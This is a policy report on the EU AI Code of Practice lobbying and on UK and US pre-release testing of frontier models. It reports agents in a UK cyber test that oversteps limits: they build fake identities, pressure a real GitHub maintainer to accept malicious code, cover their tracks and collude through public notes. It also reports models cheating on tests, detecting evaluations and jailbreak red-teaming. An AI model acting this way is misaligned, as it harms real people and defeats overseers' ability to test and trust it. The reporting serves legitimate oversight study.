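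### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Google, Microsoft and Meta argued that the drafts went "beyond the scope of the AI Act" and would hurt innovation. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The companies had a point about outside evaluators, since the Act allows purely internal testing. But a code that only repeated the Act would be of little use, even to companies that wanted to know what the law required of them.

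The chairs moved towards the companies on several other points in the third draft. According to LexisNexis (2025), they removed key performance indicators, which the AI Office could have used to check whether a company kept its commitments. On copyright, the second draft had required developers to do "due diligence" on data sets they got from others, while the third only required reasonable efforts to get adequate information about them. Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier wording would reverse the burden of proof. Authors' groups complained that the new wording left them unable to find out whether a company had used their books.

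The Code may ask for less than the law in at least one place. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about their models' energy use, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, not change parts of it. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* sets out her request that the Commission address the energy rules and explain why it thought it could not assess individual provisions. If the Commission is right about its powers, a concession to industry in the drafting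 would be hard to undo without rejecting the whole Code.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the code. The two groups relied on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of those invited to the provider workshops, which about 350 other organisations could not attend.

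Those organisations took part in working groups and large online plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand on Slido, where other participants could vote for the questions they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. When the secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, the AI Office did not provide one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Insiders said the promised minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

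The groups also questioned the Commission's choice of consultants to help the AI Office. Wavestone, which led the contract, had been helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant Copilot at French companies. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and works closely with several model providers. The third contractor, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. That work could matter a good deal when thirteen people have three weeks to deal with 354 responses, but the groups found no case of a consultant distorting a summary. A professor of public management told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The groups announced a complaint to the Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing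 EU's AI Code* (2025).

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's October 2024 announcement, which offered providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission gave a better defence at the time, when it said that the Code was addressed to providers and that drafters needed to talk to the people who would have to follow it. This is a good reason to hold the workshops, but it does not justify withholding the minutes.

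The chairs wrote in the second draft that they wanted to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". In March 2025 they planned extra workshops for campaign groups and for firms that build on others' models. Google saw the opposite imbalance, complaining in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers in the plenaries, but a participant there could do little more than vote for a question.

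There is less evidence about the last three months, when the chairs were writing the final text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. Outsiders can't tell which late changes resulted from those talks because there was no fourth draft to compare. When the Code came out, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Reporters Without Borders had already walked out of the process.

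### What researchers have found about capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Successful lobbying is therefore not always capture. For example, a company might persuade officials to drop a rule that would have harmed the public.

The study included 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, before work on the Code began. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European or British think tanks and similar bodies. The interviewers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the study records how informed observers see the companies but does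 not include the companies' own account.

Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they think about them, for example by presenting safety and innovation as opposites. Experts in 13 interviews mentioned advocacy, including private meetings and social events. Funding and other influence over academics came up in ten interviews, and control of information, such as keeping quiet about training data, came up in nine. Seven mentioned the status that officials give to technical experts and chief executives, and seven mentioned the media. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. Most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

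Several of these channels are easy to see in the Code's history. The companies' warnings about innovation were a form of agenda-setting, and the workshops gave companies direct access that lobbyists otherwise have to arrange. But the interviews can't show that either the warnings or the workshops changed a rule.

A newer and harsher study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identified 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in news articles about large global AI events. It sorted these into 27 patterns already known from industries such as tobacco and oil, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was one of the most common arguments used to justify such influence. News coverage is good evidence that companies use a tactic but not that the tactic worked,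 so the 249 instances are better read as attempts at influence.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring expertise. It used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The opposite should have been true if companies were winning arguments by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. Its method can't detect what a company tells officials in meetings or what the company knows from its own unpublished tests, and much of the influence on the Code probably came from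 these.

### Expertise or pressure?

Companies can influence rules through expertise or through pressure. Officials may change a rule because a company has told them something true and relevant, such as that a proposed test doesn't work, or because of what the company or its allies might do if they don't change it. The two can be hard to separate in one conversation. Regulators need the companies' expertise, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested".

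The Code was voluntary, so any large provider could put pressure on the drafters by threatening not to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the providers, and expected the drafters to give them just enough to get their signatures. The American government also put pressure on the EU. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies, and in April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code. Virkkunen had already promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation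 or irrelevance*, though only part of that can have gone towards lobbying on the Code.

None of this proves that pressure caused a particular change. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule that matches one group's preferences is not by itself evidence of capture. Three kinds of evidence would help show whether pressure had an effect.

A written reason for each change, saying what information persuaded the drafters, would help show whether companies influenced the Code through expertise or pressure. The chairs published their worry that outside evaluators were immature before they wrote an exception to address it, which points towards expertise. On discrimination, the public can compare the companies' request with the result, but the Commission gave no reason for it in its announcement. That fits pressure better, although the chairs may have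 found the legal argument convincing.

Researchers could also compare how the chairs treated similar requests from different respondents. For each of the 354 responses to the first draft, they could record what the respondent requested, what evidence they gave, and which requests the chairs accepted. If providers succeeded more often than campaign groups with equally good evidence, expertise could not explain the gap. Researchers would also need the minutes of the provider workshops, where a company might make its best argument.

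Some of the companies' claims can be checked against later events. For example, if developers often report that they could not find a qualified evaluator, the AI Office can ask evaluators whether they were available.

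## How does a government test a company's model before release?

In Britain and the United States, government scientists test the most capable models. A company signs a voluntary agreement and lets the scientists use a model before the public can, often with some safeguards switched off. The scientists test it for cyber, biological and chemical risks and send their findings to the company, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. The EU's Code of Practice mostly leaves testing to the companies and the evaluators they appoint.

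The British test of Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos, is a good example because UK AISI published detailed results. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix software flaws (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. UK AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

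### The agreement

In the United States, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements from August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it renegotiated to fit its new instructions from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI can now do research with all five companies and test their models before and after release.

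NIST gave several purposes for the agreements, including voluntary product improvements and a better understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition", so safety is only part of what officials want from them. In its announcement, NIST did not say how much notice a company must give, how long the testers get, or what happens if a company holds a model back. It also did not name the models in the 40 or more evaluations CAISI had completed by then. Since August 2026, a separate voluntary framework, with a classified threshold and a 30-day window, has covered early access to the models most capable of hacking.

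UK AISI has similar voluntary agreements with the major developers. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On the same day in May that CAISI announced its three agreements, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to test for dangerous abilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand harm from AI.

Events in September 2026 showed that a company's consent may not be enough for a government to test its model. The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A British official confirmed the request. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model that UK AISI had tested in the spring. Anthropic had declined to submit a model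 twice within a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

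At this first step, the company decides whether a test happens, and the American government can pressure an American company to refuse a test by a foreign government. In return for access, the British government can offer mainly useful findings and the credibility that comes from an independent test.

### What the testers get to use

The simplest form of access is the chatbot or programming interface (API) that customers will use. It is well suited to testing safeguards, because testers meet the same refusals and filters as any other user, but it doesn't reliably show what the model can do, because the model may refuse tasks it is able to perform.

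Testers want a version of the model with reduced safeguards as well as the version meant for the public. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones, and can switch off the separate filters that detect misuse. UK AISI wrote in October 2024 that it needed both the helpful-only and public versions, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off. It also asked for fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further for a particular task. Someone with enough time and money might do the same, so a test without fine-tuning could understate the danger.

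Access can also include internal documents and conversations. UK AISI asked for regular technical discussions before and during a test with the company staff who knew the model best. It wanted to learn which methods got the best performance out of the model, what safeguards the company planned, and how the model had done on the company's own tests. If the government's score is much lower than the company's, the testers may have set something up badly.

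The deepest form of access is to the model's weights, or parameters. A tester with the weights could run the model on a government computer, study its internal workings and repeat a test years later without asking anybody. UK AISI did not include weights in its 2024 list of what it needed. Companies have a strong reason to keep them private, since a thief who copied the weights would have the whole product, and the company could not get it back.

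This problem does not arise with open-weight models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

When a closed model runs on the company's servers, the company could in principle record every question the testers send. If those questions were used to train the next model, it could score well because it had seen them before. UK AISI has therefore argued for guarantees that companies won't log its tests, and it doesn't want to reveal its full methods to them. The company still controls which version of the model the testers see and how much it explains to them.

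### A secure place to work

An unreleased model is commercially valuable, and criminals could use a list of ways to make it dangerous. UK AISI said in 2024 that it gives staff only the information their role requires and regularly tests its own defences against intruders. It also uses one code name for each main company and another for each test before release, so that people outside the testing team can't tell from a message which model has arrived.

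The American agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters most for weapons risks. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give CAISI feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce that CAISI leads. For example, a nuclear specialist from the Energy Department could judge whether an answer that looks alarming to a computer scientist contains anything a weapon-maker would need.

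The government decides who attends a classified test and what information can be shared afterward. If a company's staff lack security clearance, the company may learn that its model did something worrying but not exactly why it was worrying. The list of warning signs that the nuclear agency gave Anthropic was one way around this.

### The tests for cyber, biological and chemical risk

UK AISI tries to do as much work as possible before the model arrives. It writes down its methods, the baseline scores from humans or earlier models, and the kinds of claims it expects to make, and has all of this reviewed in advance. This practice, called preregistration, saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder to choose a flattering or frightening interpretation after seeing the results.

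In 2024, UK AISI planned three levels of testing. The lightest used automated tests and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, staff would spend another one to two weeks trying by hand to draw out more of the model's abilities. After a large jump in ability, specialists would probe the model in depth, which could take several weeks. UK AISI described this as an ideal it was still working towards.

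Cyber tests are the easiest to score. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text, so testers can see at once whether it succeeded. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the British results.

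A capture-the-flag exercise may need only one trick, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. UK AISI therefore also built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones". The model starts by exploring the network and must eventually take it over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting the steps shows how close a model came even when it fails. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations.

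Biological and chemical tests give less direct answers because testers have to rely on proxies. Some of UK AISI's experts check whether a model will help with particular steps the institute has specified beforehand, while others start with a broad goal and see how far they get with the model's help. The institute also tries to imitate the likely user. If it is worried about amateurs, for example, it can take prompts from recorded conversations between amateurs and AI systems, since an expert's well-phrased question might get a better answer than an amateur's would.

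In October 2026 CAISI's partner Scale AI, a company that also sells data to AI developers, released a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. Older tests mostly asked for something plainly harmful, while DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For example, a question may ask how to synthesise a substance by a process that could make something useful or something dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored about 67%.

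More worryingly, even when a model identified a question's dangerous use, it usually answered, and the researchers found no sign that it refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

Testers also attack the safeguards directly. UK AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT, according to The New York Times. A time like this gives the company a rough idea of how much effort an attacker would need, and the company can see whether the next version takes longer.

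Since late 2025 UK AISI has published a newer kind of test, which looks at whether a model will misbehave without being asked to. It ran some of these tests on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* calls the method "still nascent". In September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

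The government chooses which dangers to test for and what counts as a worrying score. The company still has a lot of influence over how reliable the results are, because it sets the launch date and provides the model.

### The report and the company's response

Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies report back to the team after trying to fix what it found. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both described such work with the British and American institutes in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests.

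It is harder to find out how many of these problems the companies fixed before release. Neither the institute nor the companies can publish the details of an attack that still works, so outsiders have to trust their accounts, and both have some interest in describing the partnership as a success. Even so, a company would gain little from giving testers unusual access and then ignoring an easy fix, so many of the simple problems plausibly do get fixed.

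If testers find a weakness two days before a launch and the repair would take a month, UK AISI can tell the company that it is worried, but the company decides whether to wait. When the institute began working on best practice with the industry in October 2026, it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The government decides what else to do with the findings. UK AISI also shares them with national security bodies and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This could help protect a hospital network, for example, even if the company changed nothing, because the government's cyber defenders would know what kind of attack to expect. In 2024, UK AISI had not yet decided how to tell a developer about a finding that might itself be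 a national security secret.

### What reaches the public

The public got Mythos Preview's success rates and step counts, and a comparison with the next best model, within a week. The results showed that the model's hacking ability had jumped, and security experts cited them widely.

The institute has often published less. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, at one point it had published detailed evaluations of only two models, although it had tested 22 others whose names it withheld. It had made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or get models to perform illicit tasks, and had recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Readers could conclude from these totals that safeguards were generally weak, but customers could not use the totals to choose a safer product.

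More recently, UK AISI has published comparisons that include named models. In summer 2026 it found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap may be the most useful number the institute has produced for ministers, because it shows how much time they have to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

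The American public gets much less, because the administration halted CAISI's publications in June 2026. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on the British institute's website the following month.

Developers also describe outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model. The cards can be long and frank, but the company writes them and decides which findings to include.

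### When the tested models attacked real people

In late July 2026, a routine cyber test by UK AISI went wrong. The institute was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, and ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two networks. It gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which it can do as a trusted testing partner.

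On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 ran 43 times and GPT-5.6 Sol ran 35 times, so the number of runs alone probably doesn't explain the difference. However, one agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort, so they are not 19 separate failures.

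In the worst sequence, the agent researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the malicious code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people. In another case, an agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented something worse.

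The agents did this to try to solve the puzzle the testers had set. In some runs, a mistake in the testers' instructions led the agent to wrongly believe there was no solution within the rules. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents did the same with correct instructions. The institute had not told the agents to avoid real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It also had no person or software monitoring the runs as they happened.

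The institute's mistake is harder to excuse because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, four days before the British one began. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why the institute was still running models with open internet access and no better monitoring, but praises the 35-page technical report that the institute published within a week of the discovery.

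UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming them, tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring, and redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also used software to scan about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and planned a review by the nonprofit evaluator METR.

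American officials responded to the same problem on 16 October with voluntary incident practices. The practices recommend that testers let an agent reach only approved internet addresses, send that traffic through a monitored gateway, and restart a test only when senior leaders accept the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The institute and Anthropic then studied the incident separately and published their results on 23 October. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the original transcript, and the model launched the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, according to Kumari. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% of replays.

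UK AISI's researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 was using to track its work to state plainly that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not make the model attack less often. It often agreed that the attack would cause harm and went ahead, or wrongly reasoned that the target must be simulated, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once.

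The company and the government shared responsibility here in a way the agreements may not have anticipated. Anthropic had built a model that would deceive people, and the institute had removed the filters and opened the internet connection. The institute probably needed the deep access that testers ask for to find this behaviour, but using that access also exposed a stranger on GitHub to it.

### What a test can miss

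It is easier to prove that a model can do something than to prove that it can't. If Mythos Preview takes over a simulated network, it can do so at least in a simulation, but if it fails, the testers may have given it the wrong tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since the model can do at least what testers saw it do. The paper also warns that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

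Testers need to check even a model's successes, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, although finding the shortcut may be worrying in itself. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber tests.

Short testing periods make the lower bound less informative. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic's review missed it even though the company had the model, the staff and the records. A government team with two weeks and less knowledge of the model will probably miss such behaviour more often. The institute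 concludes that testing before release is necessary but that companies should put more of their effort into gradual release and continuous monitoring.

Test results also depend on how much the government spends. UK AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a low spending cap understates what a rich attacker could do. The government sets its own cap, but its budget is far smaller than a frontier developer's or a hostile state's.

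The model tested may also differ from the one the public gets, because the company may still be training it. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version that is similar enough to the final one, but wrote in 2024 that scientists did not know how to define "similar enough". After release, the company may add web search or other tools, and outsiders may invent better software for running the model as an agent.

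Mythos's scores in the British tests rose within weeks. In April it finished The Last Ones three times out of ten. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, by the institute's 13 May update it had finished it six times out of ten and had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system about three times out of ten.

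A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. According to a table that the website Failure First compiled from Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview showed signs of detecting a test without saying so in about 29% of cases. Testers can try to make the setting more realistic, but they have many clues to hide. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent in a sealed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

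This matters most for tests of whether a model will misbehave. A model that acts well because it thinks someone is watching can pass such a test and still be dangerous. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did in July when it treated real people as part of an exercise. In both cases the test result depends on what the model believes about its situation, which testers can't reliably determine.

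Finally, outside scientists can't repeat most of these tests to confirm the results. The questions are kept secret so that developers can't train on them, some of the results are classified, and customers can't buy the version with its filters removed. The developer can check some of the work, as Anthropic did with its replays, but it has an interest in the result.

### Checking by other governments

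A second government can do some of the checking that the public can't. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December, both done before the models were released. These were the two detailed evaluations that Raconteur counted. The testers found similar cyber risks in both models. They also found several ways around the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did much better than other models in biological research. Both models are now far behind today's, but the tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model and publish findings that named it.

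Cooperation has since spread to more countries, though most of it concerns testing methods. Ten countries besides Britain have set up bodies like UK AISI, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Many of these bodies belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on good practice for evaluations. UK AISI has also made separate agreements with Australia and Germany. In a joint exercise in July 2025, the network's members tried out ways of testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Such exercises can show whether two teams get the same score from the same test before anyone relies on it. Taking part gives a member no right to see a company's unreleased model, so a country without its own access agreement still has to wait for release or rely on what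 another government will share.

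## How voluntary is pre-release testing in the United States?

Testing is voluntary by law. No federal statute requires a developer to show officials a model before release, and President Trump ruled out compulsory licensing when he ordered a testing scheme in June 2026. But a developer would have good reason to hesitate to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the White House's request.

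### What Trump ordered

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack. By the same deadline, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers that could give the government early access to the models that did best on the test. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA shared the lead. They had to consult NIST, but the White House text does not mention CAISI, the testing centre within NIST.

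A model that passes a threshold on the test becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so the order would not cover a model that could design a biological virus but hacked poorly. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the decision on each model, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the director decides which models qualify. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

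Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and electricity companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March. In early January its engineers notice that the model is unusually good at breaking into computers. They ask the government whether the model is covered. NSA staff run the classified test, and the director decides that it is.

The developer may now let officials use the model for up to 30 days before it reaches the banks and electricity companies, which the order calls "trusted partners", so access could begin on 30 January. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as several news reports say, so officials would have about six weeks' notice of the public launch. During February the developer and the government choose the partners together. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are likely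 candidates, because Trump also told officials in the order to help such organisations get covered models for their own defence.

Nothing in Section 3 lets the testers stop the release, even if they find something alarming on 27 February. The order sets no pass mark and requires no approval. The developer could also have offered five days instead of 30, or none. Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to a commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute.

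Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, as writing that a developer can decline the program but not the label. The order does not limit the NSA's test to models that companies volunteer. Before release, the agency would usually need the developer's help to run the test, but afterwards it could use the model like any customer. The label carries no legal duties under the order, though it would show other parts of the government which models to worry about.

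The no-licensing clause is also narrow, because it applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that the law already gives to a department, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The draft that Trump didn't sign

In May, Trump was about to sign a version with a longer window. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text. Its Section 3 is almost word for word the same, including the clause against licensing, but it let developers give the government up to 90 days of access. For the model in the example, access could have started on 1 December 2026.

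Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo cited some reports that he called it off because leading chief executives could not attend. Politico reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign.

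When the 30-day version came out, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because the labs could now comply without delaying their releases. The change made little difference on paper, since a developer could offer a single day under either text. It matters much more if companies feel obliged to offer the whole period, as Sacks probably expected.

### The framework

A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Google also attended. A source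 quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Nolan writes that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

The White House did not publish the framework's text. Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed on it and spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. They said it leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials told industry they might add open models later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

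Because of the exclusion, the government gets no head start on open models, which hackers can download on the same day as officials. But the most capable open models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to send them to the NSA first anyway.

Officials asked companies to submit versions as close to the final product as possible. This avoids a problem UK AISI has with early versions, where test results may not apply to the released model. But it also leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

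During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would review it, with no single office in charge. The leaked details also include a limit on access by "employees". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a large concession, since AI companies use their unreleased models heavily for programming and research. Such a limit would also benefit the public, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside knows it exists. OpenAI traced its July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, partly to an unreleased model. But "employees" might mean government employees, because the order requires protection against insiders while officials hold a company's model.

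The people briefed said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It isn't known which trusted partners will get early access or whether they could include a foreign government, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The European Union would not comment, and Britain did not answer. In September, the administration asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, which suggests that even a close ally would have to wait.

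No leak explains what happens if the government and the developer disagree about a model.

### Why it is secret

The order classified the hacking test but not the framework. When reporters pointed this out, the White House official said that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". People familiar with the 4 August meeting told Mitchell that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing.

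Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the approach more broadly at a security conference that day. He said formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours, and that the government needs a "flexible, adaptable structure" for exchanging information with companies, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Semafor's *View* made a better case for secrecy than officials did. It argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. A government would want to keep that private, as it would with a weapon.

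There is good reason to keep the test secret. If its contents got out, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills the NSA fears most. These risks are a much weaker reason to hide who may take part, how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners, because officials had already shown those rules to competing companies.

### Who objected

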